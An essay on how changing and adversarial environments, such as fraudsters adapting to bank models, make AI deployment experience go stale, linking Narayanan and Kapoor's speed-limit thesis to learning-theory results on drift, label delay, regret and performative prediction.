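# How changing and adversarial environments make AI deployment experience go stale

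## What it means for deployment experience to go stale

Many AI systems improve through use. A bank that screens card payments with a machine-learning model keeps a record of each payment, waits to find out which ones were fraudulent, and trains the next version of the model on the results. An organisation's deployment experience is the data and lessons it gains by running a system on real cases and seeing the outcomes. Content moderation, financial trading and traffic management rely on the same kind of learning. In all these fields, the people the system acts on can change what they do. When they do, some of the old experience goes stale, meaning it no longer describes new cases.

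Card fraud in the United Kingdom is a simple example. Banks often protect online purchases by sending the cardholder a one-time passcode to confirm who is buying. Remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by mail order, had been falling for some years. In 2024 cases rose by 22 per cent to nearly 2.6 million and losses by 11 per cent to just under £400 million, according to industry figures in Credit Connect's *Over £1.17bn lost to fraud in 2024*. LBC's *Jump in unauthorised fraud cases last year* (2025) reports that, according to the banking trade body UK Finance, criminals had changed tactics and were sometimes tricking people into disclosing their passcodes.

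A fraud model might be trained on payments made before criminals could talk people out of their passcodes. In those records, a correct passcode would have been good evidence that the cardholder was making the purchase. Once criminals could get the codes, correct passcodes began to accompany thefts too. A frozen model, which its owner does not update after training, becomes less accurate when this happens. The bank also learns of its mistakes late, since a customer may take weeks to notice a payment and dispute it. The time between a system's decision and the discovery of whether it was right is called the label delay. The British figures record a declining type of fraud that came back as criminals changed their methods. They count frauds, not model errors, so nobody can tell from them how much accuracy any bank lost.

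Statisticians call an environment nonstationary when the relation between a system's inputs and what is true changes over time. Researchers call this change drift and measure it as the difference between the data distributions at two times.

### Why the outside world may limit the speed of AI

Staleness matters to a wider dispute about how fast AI can transform the economy. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the transformation will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods, such as large language models, from developing products that use them and from adopting those products. They say methods can advance quickly, but applications in high-stakes settings advance slowly because developers have to learn from real use. A speed limit, in this sense, is the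 bound that the pace of real-world feedback places on how fast AI can improve or spread in a domain.

Part of their argument is that AI improves through experience more slowly when errors can cause harm. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours. Losing a game did no harm, so it could play as many as the computers allowed. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and this driving produced better data for improving the technology. That loop took more than two decades. Safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the one before.

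Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that organisations rely on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, so the learning may have to happen separately in each sector and sometimes in each organisation. Privacy concerns also discourage firms from pooling what they learn. Where AI could discover new things only by experimenting on people or economies, they expect societies to stop those experiments from growing quickly. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote, "Now AI needs to learn by doing." Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI systems lie outside those systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

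Narayanan later gave some measurements in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote at a machine-learning conference. His group tested AI agents that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The group used ten to twelve measures of reliability, covering whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task, copes with small changes in its environment, can tell that it has failed, and fails in ways that are recoverable. The results support the view that reliability lags behind capability, but they don't show whether deployment experience is the only thing that can close the gap. Coping with a small change in a test is also much easier than coping with years of drift.

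### From slow learning to learning that expires

The main examples in the essay's section on speed are lessons that are hard to learn but stay valid once learned, and nothing in the section depends on a changing environment. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a useful warning has to come before then. The tool was wrong from its first day, and fixing such a fault is work that ends once the system is reliable, whereas drift requires continuing work to keep a system reliable.

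Adversaries do appear later in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, under the heading of risks, but there the point is that AI helps defenders, for example by finding flaws in their own software before attackers do. The two men have made the point about staleness elsewhere. Hendrix (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, interviewed them about their book of that name. Narayanan observed that new types of speech constantly test a platform's moderation policies, and Kapoor described online communities that discuss eating disorders in slang so as to get round the filters. Joining this observation to the speed limit gives a stronger argument than the one in the essay:

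1. Uses of AI with serious consequences need deployment experience before they become reliable.
2. In some domains that experience loses its value as people and circumstances change.
3. Fresh experience arrives only as fast as real cases occur and their outcomes come to light.
4. In those domains, therefore, the need for real-world feedback never ends and the speed limit never lifts.

If experience keeps going stale and a system cannot do without it, the system will always need new feedback, as the conclusion claims. But the premises don't establish the conclusion's other claim, that this need limits anyone's speed. That depends on how fast old experience loses value, how fast new experience arrives, and how much of it a system needs, none of which the premises specify.

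Suppose a bank confirms 100,000 frauds a month, and its store of past cases loses 5 per cent of its value each month. The store grows quickly at first, but once it is worth two million current cases, the monthly loss equals the 100,000 cases gained, and further collecting no longer increases its value. If the bank learns of every fraud two months late, each case has lost about a tenth of its value on arrival, and the ceiling drops to about 1.8 million. Researchers can express the rate of loss as a half-life of data, the time after which a dataset is worth as much as current data half its size. In this example, the half-life is between 13 and 14 months.

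So expiry can limit the amount of useful experience, but the limit isn't necessarily low. Two million cases may be plenty for an excellent model, and the bank could raise the limit by sharing data with other banks or learn more from the same cases with a better learning method. A trading firm that can test an idea only once in each market cycle is much worse off than a payment network with millions of transactions a day, even if their data go stale at the same rate.

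### What makes experience go stale

Some drift would occur even if nobody had deployed a model. People coin words, a war or an election brings new subjects into conversation, and shoppers take up new ways to pay. A moderation model trained before such a change has no examples of what follows. The pace of these changes does not depend on how good the model is, and the organisation that runs it can do little except notice them and relearn.

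In other cases, deploying a model changes the data it predicts. This is called a performative effect, and it can occur whether or not anyone means harm. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as its basic examples. A navigation app makes a self-negating prediction when it forecasts a clear road and sends thousands of drivers down it, which fills the road.

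People also adapt to decisions made about them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, by Miller, Milli and Hardt, distinguishes gaming a rule from improving the quality the rule is meant to reward. Suppose a lender favours applicants with low card balances. One applicant pays off a debt, and another moves the same debt somewhere the lender does not look. Both now show lower balances, but the first has become a safer borrower, so the rule still works for that person. Only the second change makes the lender's experience misleading.

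Adversarial drift comes from people who change their behaviour to defeat the system, such as the passcode thieves and the users of coded slang. When attackers are responding to a deployed model, adversarial drift is a hostile kind of performative effect. It deserves separate treatment because fraudsters, unlike commuters who crowd a recommended road, search for the model's mistakes and repeat whatever works. Attackers can also leave a strong defence alone and go elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. The passcode thieves, for example, could target the cardholder instead of breaking the security technology. A bank that watches only one channel may therefore mistake displacement for success. According to a guest article for UK Finance (2026), institutions continue to prevent large amounts of fraud, yet criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4 per cent more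 than the year before.

The cause of drift matters because different causes need different remedies. Comparing datasets from different years shows how much drift occurred, but usually not why. If the drift is a response to the model, a designer may be able to predict it. Security researchers do this with a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding, as when smugglers study a coastguard's patrols before choosing a route. This method does not help a designer predict changes that aren't responses to the model, such as an election or a new payment app.

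### What "permanent" could mean

People who call the speed limit permanent could mean several things. The mildest claim is that upkeep never ends. Tarleton Gillespie, who has written a book on content moderation, takes this view in Columbia Engineering's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI*, suggesting that we treat moderation as an ongoing effort in the face of "innovative adversaries and changing cultural values". A system that needs constant upkeep can still perform very well, and the upkeep may shrink if AI takes over collecting examples and retraining.

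A stronger claim is that there is an error floor, the lowest error a learner can reach while drift continues, however much old data it has. Mathematicians have derived such floors under particular assumptions about drift. A floor might be too low for users to notice, or high enough to rule out some uses of AI. It would fall if the drift slowed, but errors due to plain unpredictability would remain. Because of that unpredictability, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

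The strongest claim is that AI in a drifting domain can never improve faster than fresh feedback allows, even with better algorithms and more computing power. The fourth line of the argument depends on this claim, and neither of the weaker claims establishes it. A spam filter might always need new examples every week and never catch all spam, yet still improve sharply each time its developers build it on a more capable language model.

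### What would count against the speed limit

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to settle what evidence would bear on the original thesis. Cotra summarised the thesis as being about the wait for real-world data and people's reluctance to serve as guinea pigs. Narayanan largely agreed. He added that systems can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers need not always write special code for them, but he thought this learning would often have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks.

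Cotra's doubt was about transfer, which means using skills from areas where data is easy to collect, such as games, code and simulations, in areas where it is hard to collect. She suggested that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real-world examples an AI lawyer needs from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan accepted that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or "truly convincing simulations", would count against the speed limit. He said the most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world capability purely or mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. A general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box would also have shifted his view considerably.

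These tests suit tasks that stay the same. For a changing task, a system built in a lab would have to keep working after people adapted to it, and a convincing simulation would have to include their adaptations. Simulating traffic on a wet road is already hard, and simulating a fraud that no criminal has yet thought of is a different kind of problem. An AI that invents attacks for defenders to train on might manage some of it. Transfer would still help a great deal. If each change in the environment requires 10,000 new examples instead of ten million, developers will still need new data each time, but the amount may be too small to hold anyone back.

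The conversation came closest to discussing staleness when it turned to whether an AI could run a company. Narayanan doubted that this was a fixed ability, since success in business means having an edge over rivals, who may be using the same AI. Cotra compared such measures to a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Her example was the share of live software issues that AI solves. As soon as AI can deal with one type of issue, people give it all the issues of that type, and the ones left over are those it cannot solve. The same caution applies to a bank whose fraud losses stay level for five years, because its model may have become far better while criminals became far more skilled.

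The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied directly to their essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group pointed out that teenagers learn to drive within months while practising only occasionally, and that some can drive tolerably after twenty hours or less. It argued that self-driving cars probably took two decades because their learning methods needed too much data, and it saw no reason to assume that AI's data efficiency will stop improving, or will stop at the human level. Objecting that teenagers have already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move concedes much of the critics' argument, because this is the kind of transfer Cotra had in mind.

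The same reply only partly answers the argument from staleness. A more efficient learner might recognise a new scam after five examples where today's model needs 5,000. But someone would still be the victim in each of those five cases, and the bank would still have to find out about them. Greater efficiency reduces the number of cases a system must see, but it doesn't shorten the label delay. That delay might be minutes for spam, but it is three years for a loan that fails in its third year.

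*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a later critique, separately objects that slow adoption reveals something about institutions, not about the technology. That is a fair warning against reading a hospital's or a bank's slowness as proof of a speed limit. But deployment experience would also go stale at a firm with no regulator and an enthusiastic staff, because the missing information does not exist until people act.

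### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can establish that no learner gets below a certain error if the environment drifts in a specified way, but finding out whether payments or posts drift that way requires measurement. The easiest measurement is to train a model on old data, freeze it and score it on newer data. This shows how fast the model's performance decays, sometimes as a half-life. It cannot show how people would have responded to that model, because nobody used it on them.

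Records from deployed systems include people's responses, but they are harder to interpret because companies change their models, rules and staff at the same time, and undiscovered fraud never enters the record. Security agencies that have used Stackelberg strategies, which plan for an opponent's response, can offer evidence on whether such planning works against real opponents, though an agency can rarely leave some sites unprotected for comparison. Trials of faster updating address a narrower question. If a model does much better when retrained daily instead of monthly, slow maintenance was causing part of the loss in performance, and the organisation can fix that part without waiting for anything new to happen.

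Comparisons with human experts are necessary because human experience goes stale too. An investigator who learned the job before the passcode scams also had to learn it again. If human and AI experience goes stale at the same rate, a changing environment makes the work harder for both and gives no reason to expect AI to fall behind.

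## How much a learner can know in a drifting world

A bank that retrains its fraud model has to decide how far back the training data should go. Yesterday's payments alone include few frauds, so the model will learn patterns that just happened to occur that day. Five years of payments include plenty of frauds, but many of them show how criminals used to work. Computer scientists have studied this tradeoff since the early 1990s, and they can now say how much error remains even with the best compromise, for a given pace of drift.

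### The best window of past data

Suppose a learner trains only on the r most recent cases. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) splits the resulting error into a statistical part and a drift part. Both add to the mistakes that even the best available rule would make, since some frauds look exactly like honest payments.

The statistical error comes from having a limited sample. With r cases, it is about √(v/r), so the learner needs four times as many cases to halve it. Here v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a family might contain every rule that flags either all payments above some amount or all payments below it. These rules can label two payments of different sizes in all four possible ways, but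 none can flag the smallest and largest of three payments and pass the middle one, so the VC dimension is two. Rules that add up ten weighted measurements of a payment and flag it when the total is positive have a VC dimension of ten. A more flexible family can fit more real patterns but also more coincidences, so the learner needs more data to tell them apart.

The drift error comes from using old cases. Let D be the most that the distribution of cases can change from one case to the next, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. A case that is r steps old may come from a distribution that differs from today's by up to rD, so the drift error is about rD and grows with the window.

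The total error is then about √(v/r) + rD. Lengthening the window lowers the statistical error and raises the drift error, and the best window is roughly the one that makes them equal:

1. Set √(v/r) equal to rD.
2. Square both sides, which gives v/r = r²D².
3. Solve for r. The best window is r = (v/D²)^(1/3).
4. Put this value back into either part of the error. Each part equals (vD)^(1/3).

The total error is smallest at a window 37 per cent shorter, but it is less than 6 per cent lower there, so theorists usually ignore the difference.

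The error floor is therefore about (vD)^(1/3). Once the bank's archive covers the best window, adding another decade of old records does not lower the floor.

A cleverer way of using the old records would not help either, at least in the worst case. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proves that no learner can guarantee an error within ε of the best rule's unless the drift per case is below a constant times ε³/v. Halving that gap would require the world to change eight times more slowly. *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) gives a method that achieves this lower bound on error up to a constant factor. Mazzetto and Upfal later extended the lower bound to other patterns of drift. For any learner, some sequence of changes within the permitted drift will, with a probability of at least one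 in eight, produce an error of the same order as the lower bound.

### A worked example

The theorems do not specify the constants in their formulas. Setting them all to one gives rough magnitudes, though comparisons between cases are more reliable than the individual values.

If the drift is 0.001 a day, a kind of fraud that makes up 2 per cent of payments today will make up between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent tomorrow. For a bank that sees 1,000 cases a day, that is a drift of one millionth per case. With a model whose VC dimension is 10, the best window is then about 21,500 cases, or 21.5 days. The statistical error and the drift error are each about 0.022, so together they put the model's error rate about 4 percentage points above that of the best rule.

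A bank with ten times the traffic sees 10,000 cases a day, so the drift between one case and the next is only a tenth as large. Its best window holds 100,000 cases but covers just 10 days, and each part of the error falls to 0.01, which roughly halves the total error. Because the error falls with the cube root of traffic, halving it again would take about eight times as much traffic.

The same cube root limits how much a better learner can gain. Cotra thought transfer might reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of a thousand. Without drift, the number needed for a given accuracy is proportional to v, so this reduction is equivalent to dividing v by a thousand. With drift, dividing v by a thousand would lower the error floor tenfold, after which it might be too low to matter.

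The VC dimension is a crude guide for the largest models. A neural network may have a VC dimension in the millions, and a value of one million in the example gives an error floor of 100 per cent. That is plainly wrong for networks in use, which learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires. For such models, the calculation shows that drift raises the error floor and traffic lowers it, but the actual level of the floor has to be measured.

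### What a label delay adds

So far the bank has learned immediately whether each payment was fraudulent. Suppose instead that it finds out after 30 days. Its newest labelled case is then 30 days old, and the distribution may have moved by 30 × 0.001, or 0.03, since then. This amount adds to the other two errors but does not depend on r, so the best window is still 21.5 days long, but now it runs from 51.5 days ago to 30 days ago.

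| Cases a day | Best window | Statistical error | Drift error in the window | Error from a 30-day delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.5 days | 0.0215 | 0.0215 | 0.03 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 days | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.034 |

More traffic does not reduce the error caused by delayed labels. For a bank that handles a million cases a day but gets its labels a month late, the delay causes almost all the remaining error. The drift error is the daily drift times the length of the window, and the delay error is the daily drift times the delay, so the delay causes more error than drift within the window whenever the delay is longer than the best window.

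The figure of 0.03 is an upper limit, but at least half of it is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose one kind of payment makes up 3 per cent of the total. Over the past month, these payments may have gradually turned from honest to fraudulent, or they may have stayed honest. A learner with no labels from that month has to guess, and whatever it guesses, it will get at least half of these payments wrong in one of the two cases. That is at least 1.5 per cent of all payments. More computing power doesn't help, because the month's records look the same in both cases until the labels arrive.

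In practice the bank would know a little more. It sees payments without delay, so it may notice a sudden surge in an unusual pattern before anyone has disputed a charge. Investigators can also call a few dozen customers and get labels the same day. Both methods give the bank information sooner, but it has to pay for them again each time the world changes.

### Finding the window when nobody knows the drift

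The formula for the best window contains D, which no bank knows. This kept the theory out of practical use for decades. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose the window without estimating the drift.

Their method starts with a tiny window and repeatedly tests whether to double it. Suppose the window holds the latest 8,000 cases. Doubling it to 16,000 would cut the statistical error by about 29 per cent, which the learner can calculate in advance, but the extra 8,000 cases may be out of date. To check, the learner finds the largest difference in error rate between the two windows for any rule in its family. If that difference is small enough to be chance, the method doubles the window and repeats the test. If it is larger, something has changed within the past 16,000 cases, and the method stops at 8,000.

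The learner can run this test for a yes-or-no classifier by training one extra model. The learner reverses the labels of the newer half of the cases, keeps those of the older half, and looks for a rule that fits the mixture. If the two halves follow the same pattern, no rule can do much better than random guessing. A rule that fits well identifies a kind of case whose label has changed.

Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the method's error is within a constant factor of what a learner could guarantee if it knew the drift in advance. The constants in the proof are large, and finding the best-fitting rule exactly is too slow for many kinds of model, although an approximation will do. When the data don't drift, the method keeps doubling the amount of data it uses until it has used nearly all of it. So a learner loses little by not knowing how fast the data drift. The minimum error remains, because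 it comes from the drift itself.

### Losses that add up over time

Theorists use regret to track whether a system's losses die away over the years, which a single day's error rate cannot show. Regret is the total extra loss a learner incurs compared with someone who always knew the best decision for the day. In a world that stays the same, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average extra loss per day shrinks towards zero, as it would after a one-time loss.

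In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) studied decisions whose losses change over time. They took the largest change in any decision's loss from each period to the next and called the sum of these changes V. They proved that over T periods, every method's worst-case regret is at least a constant times V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This bound applies to a broad class of fairly smooth problems with noisy feedback, in which the loss from a mixture of two decisions is never more than the average of their losses.

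They also showed that a standard learning method can reach it by forgetting everything and restarting every b periods. Relearning after each restart adds about √b to the regret, and there are T/b restarts, so this part of the regret totals about T/√b. Between restarts, the method works toward one fixed decision while the best decision moves, which adds up to about bV in total. Setting the two parts equal gives b = (T/V)^(2/3), and each part is then about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This is the same calculation as for the window, with the time between restarts replacing the window length.

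Dividing the total loss by T gives an average loss of about (V/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average change per period. The long-run average loss depends on how fast the total change V grows. Going from a thousand periods to a million cuts the average loss about 32-fold if nothing ever changes, tenfold if the total change is fixed, and about threefold if the total change grows as the square root of time. If the total change grows in proportion to time, the average loss does not fall at all. Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can make the average loss vanish under proportional change, but that it can vanish whenever the total change grows more slowly.

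The losses a learner suffers while adapting can fade even if the world never stops changing, as long as the changes become steadily rarer or smaller. Drivers' behavior might change this way as they settle into new habits after a navigation app arrives. But if criminals invent as many new tricks in the tenth year as in the first, a bank will keep suffering losses while it learns to respond.

### When a system sees only the results of its own choices

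Many deployed systems get even less feedback than this. A bank that declines a payment rarely learns whether the payment was legitimate. *Hedging the Drift* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) gives the example of a navigation service that observes delays only on the roads its drivers took. Theorists call these bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because gamblers learn nothing about the machines they don't play.

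*Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi) proves that with K options, regret must reach the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The proof imagines slot machines that pay out half the time, except for one that pays slightly more often. A gambler needs about 1/e² plays to detect a small advantage of size e through the noise. After about that many plays, the casino picks a new better-paying machine at random. The gambler is therefore just about to identify the better machine when it changes, and what they have learned doesn't help them find the next one.

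Better measurements would remove the noise but not the need to keep checking. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) analyzes the case where every play reveals a machine's exact value. Even then, a machine the gambler isn't playing can become the best one without the gambler noticing, so the gambler has to keep trying the others, and most of those tries are wasted. Similarly, a bank that blocks every payment from some country won't find out that the fraudsters have left unless it lets some payments through.

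A learner doesn't need to know V in advance. The method of Cheung and colleagues divides time into blocks, tries different window lengths across them, and increasingly uses those that have earned the most reward. This added some regret when the drift was slow. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, removed this extra regret for smooth problems with a single clear best decision.

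*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that learn skills on changing websites, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It analyzes an agent that learns from its last W attempts. A change to a site affects at most W later attempts, because after that the agent no longer learns from any attempt made before the change. The total harm from outdated experience is therefore at most W times the total change, and this limit is higher for an agent with a longer memory because each change can affect more of its attempts.

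### Experience as a stock that wears out

A sharp window makes proofs easier, but experience can also fade gradually, as it did for the bank whose store of past cases stopped growing at two million. If q is the amount of new experience each month and s is the share of the existing stock that keeps its value from one month to the next, then next month's stock is s times this month's, plus q. The stock levels off at q/(1−s).

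If data have a half-life of six months, s is about 0.89 a month and the stock of useful experience levels off at about nine months' inflow. An organisation has 75 per cent of the most it will ever hold after one year of collecting, and 94 per cent after two. A competitor that starts two years late can therefore nearly catch up in another two, so having the longest records gives little lasting advantage. The six-month figure is only an illustration, though researchers have measured half-lives for text.

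The stock model treats the half-life as a property of the data alone, but in the window calculation old data lose their value sooner for an organisation that has plenty of new data. When traffic in the worked example rose tenfold, the best window shrank from 21.5 days to 10 because the bank no longer needed the oldest cases. The number of cases worth using rose only about 4.6 times, whereas the stock model would predict a tenfold rise in the stock. The stock model therefore overstates the advantage of size, and a half-life measured on a small dataset may be too long for a large one.

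A learner can also build the fading into its training by giving older cases less weight. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses any such set of weights and again finds a learning error and a drift error. The learning error depends on the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would average out as much noise. By the paper's formula, weights that halve every six months give the same effective sample size as about 17 months of equally weighted data. That figure accounts for noise but not for the added error from drift, so it is not comparable with the nine-month stock.

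*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) keeps a running estimate of how common a rare class such as fraud is, replacing a share α of the old value at each step. The noise in the estimate grows as √α, while its lag behind the true frequency is the drift per step divided by α. The best choice of α again leaves an error proportional to the cube root of the drift.

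Ordinary neural-network training makes small corrections, each of which fits the model a little better to the newest cases and a little worse to older ones. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, studied how well this procedure follows a moving target. The model reacts too much to noise if the corrections are large and falls behind the target if they are small. Even with the best correction size, its distance from the target settles at a level that grows with the cube root of the drift. Momentum, a common technique that blends each correction with earlier ones to smooth out noise, makes the model lag further because the earlier corrections point to where the target used to be. Their proofs cover problems with a single best solution, but they saw the same effect in experiments on a small neural network. An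 organisation that applies a training recipe designed for a fixed dataset to a changing one may therefore get more error than the drift makes unavoidable.

### Where the floor is lower

All these floors are worst cases. They hold for the hardest sequence of changes that the limit on drift allows, and real changes are often easier to handle.

Cleaner data lower the error considerably. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, studied cases in which some rule in the family is always exactly right and the labels contain no mistakes. The statistical error then falls roughly as v/r instead of √(v/r), and the floor drops to about (vD)^(1/2). In the worked example, the best window would be about three days, and each part of the error would be about 0.003, a seventh of the earlier figure.

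Fraud labels do contain mistakes, since some victims never complain and some customers dispute payments they made. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that the lower error floor can still be reached if the mistakes are random and each label is more likely to be right than wrong, but the method that reaches it may need an enormous amount of computing. For rules based on weighted sums, they gave a fast method whose error depends on the cube root of the drift. They also gave strong evidence, resting on an unproved conjecture, that no fast method can do better. For this kind of problem, then, some of the error that seems to come from a lack of fresh data is due to limited computing power.

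Much of the change in a stream of data is also harmless. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, measured drift by how much it changes the performance of the rules the learner is considering. If shoppers switch to a new brand of phone and no rule gets better or worse at spotting fraud, the measured drift is zero. Their bounds are never looser than earlier ones based on the raw difference between distributions, and some are much tighter.

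Changes can also cancel out. Mazzetto and Upfal describe two small groups of cases whose labels flip back and forth, so the distribution changes at every step but stays close to its current state. Older methods, designed for changes that accumulate, would discard most of the data and have an error of about D^(1/3). A learner that detects the pattern can use its whole history and reduce the error to about D. Spending that alternates between weekdays and weekends is one example of such a change.

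Regular drift can be predicted. If a scam's share of payments has risen by a tenth of a percentage point every day for three months, a bank with month-old labels can add three points to its latest figure. If its estimate of the trend is off by 10%, the delay causes an error of 0.3 percentage points instead of 3. In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2019), Cheung and colleagues point out that a learner could work out the process behind the changes if there were one, but that this fails when the changes are arbitrary or hostile. A learner's error on seasonal shopping or commuter traffic is therefore likely to be well below the worst case. Fraudsters, however, have a reason to break any trend that a bank can extrapolate.

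In these calculations, the learner cannot influence the pace of drift, whether the drift is hostile or harmless. That assumption is doubtful when people respond to the model. If a more accurate model leads criminals to change their methods faster, D rises as the model improves, and part of the gain from better learning disappears.

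## Models that change the behaviour they predict

Unlike other drift, drift caused by people's responses to a model stops if the organisation leaves the model unchanged and people finish responding. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and three colleagues, uses this fact to develop a mathematical theory of when repeated retraining leads to a model that needs no further changes to keep up with people's responses.

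### Stable and optimal models

The theory starts from a distribution map, a function that takes a model and gives the distribution of cases that would follow if an organisation deployed it. A model's performative risk is its average loss on those cases. A fraud model can do well on last year's payments and still have a high performative risk, because fraudsters will change what they do once the bank starts using it.

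A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin-tossing example to show that these can be different models, and the same arithmetic applies to loans.

Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. At a neutral interest rate, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would repay. Borrowers predicted to repay more often get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay. Each point a group's prediction is above 50 per cent raises its repayment rate by 0.2 points, and each point below lowers it by the same amount. If the lender predicts 70 per cent for the first group, 74 per cent repay. Retraining on that result raises the prediction to 74 per cent, which raises repayment to 74.8 per cent. With further retraining,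 the prediction settles at 75 per cent, where it matches the outcome. The prediction for the second group settles at 25 per cent.

The optimal predictions are about 83 and 17 per cent, although 77 and 23 per cent would then repay. These predictions push borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, two of the theory's four founders, call this steering in a later survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*. They contrast it with learning, which means fitting patterns that already exist. In this example, steering also makes more people in the second group default.

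A lender can check whether its model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To check that the model is optimal, the lender would have to know how borrowers would respond to every other model, and learning this can take a great many real-world trials. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search method that assumes little about how people respond. For a model with ten adjustable parameters, the worst-case bound on the method's average excess loss falls only as the twelfth root of the number of deployments, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. A lender that could describe borrowers' responses with a simple formula would need far less data, but if the formula were wrong, some error would remain however much data it collected.

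Retraining is much simpler, and it often produces a model close enough to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitable losses, the maximum distance between a stable model and an optimal one is proportional to how strongly people respond. Without those conditions, the result can be poor. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, that retraining can even settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

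### When retraining settles down

Suppose a museum publishes a weekly forecast of how far Saturday's attendance will exceed its usual level, in hundreds of visitors. If the forecast is zero, attendance averages 10 units above the usual level. Each unit added to the forecast changes that average by e units, so the average is 10 + e × forecast. The museum starts with a forecast of zero, then sets each new forecast to the average that followed the previous one. For simplicity, assume it can measure that average exactly.

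| Forecast | e = −0.5 | e = −1.2 | e = −1.2, moving only halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 3rd | 5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 7.5 | 12.4 | 4.55 |
| 5th | 6.25 | −4.9 | 4.545 |

When e is −0.5, some people stay away if they expect a crowd, and the forecasts settle near 6.67. When e is −1.2, the forecasts swing more and more widely, until the museum is packed one Saturday and empty the next.

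A correct forecast exists even then, since a forecast of 4.55 would produce an attendance of 4.55. Economists showed in 1954 that some published forecast will come true whenever the outcome has fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. Retraining doesn't reach the correct forecast because each correction overshoots. A forecast one unit above 4.55 produces an attendance 1.2 units below 4.55, so the next forecast is 1.2 units too low.

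Perdomo and colleagues found a general condition under which this does not happen. Retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where the three symbols have the following meanings:

- **ε, the sensitivity,** is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
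- **γ, the strong convexity,** is the least curvature of the loss. If it is high, a model that strays from the best one quickly does worse, so the data hold the best model firmly in place.
- **β, the smoothness constant,** is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. If it is high, small changes in the cases push hard on the model.

Changing the model by one unit moves the data by up to ε. This changes the slope of the loss by up to εβ, which moves the best model by up to εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below one, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. In the museum example, with squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so retraining converges when e is between −1 and 1.

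The value of e also determines how long the initial error lasts. The museum removes 99 per cent of it in seven rounds when e is −0.5, but needs 44 rounds when e is −0.9. A firm that retrains once a month would need seven months in the first case and nearly four years in the second.

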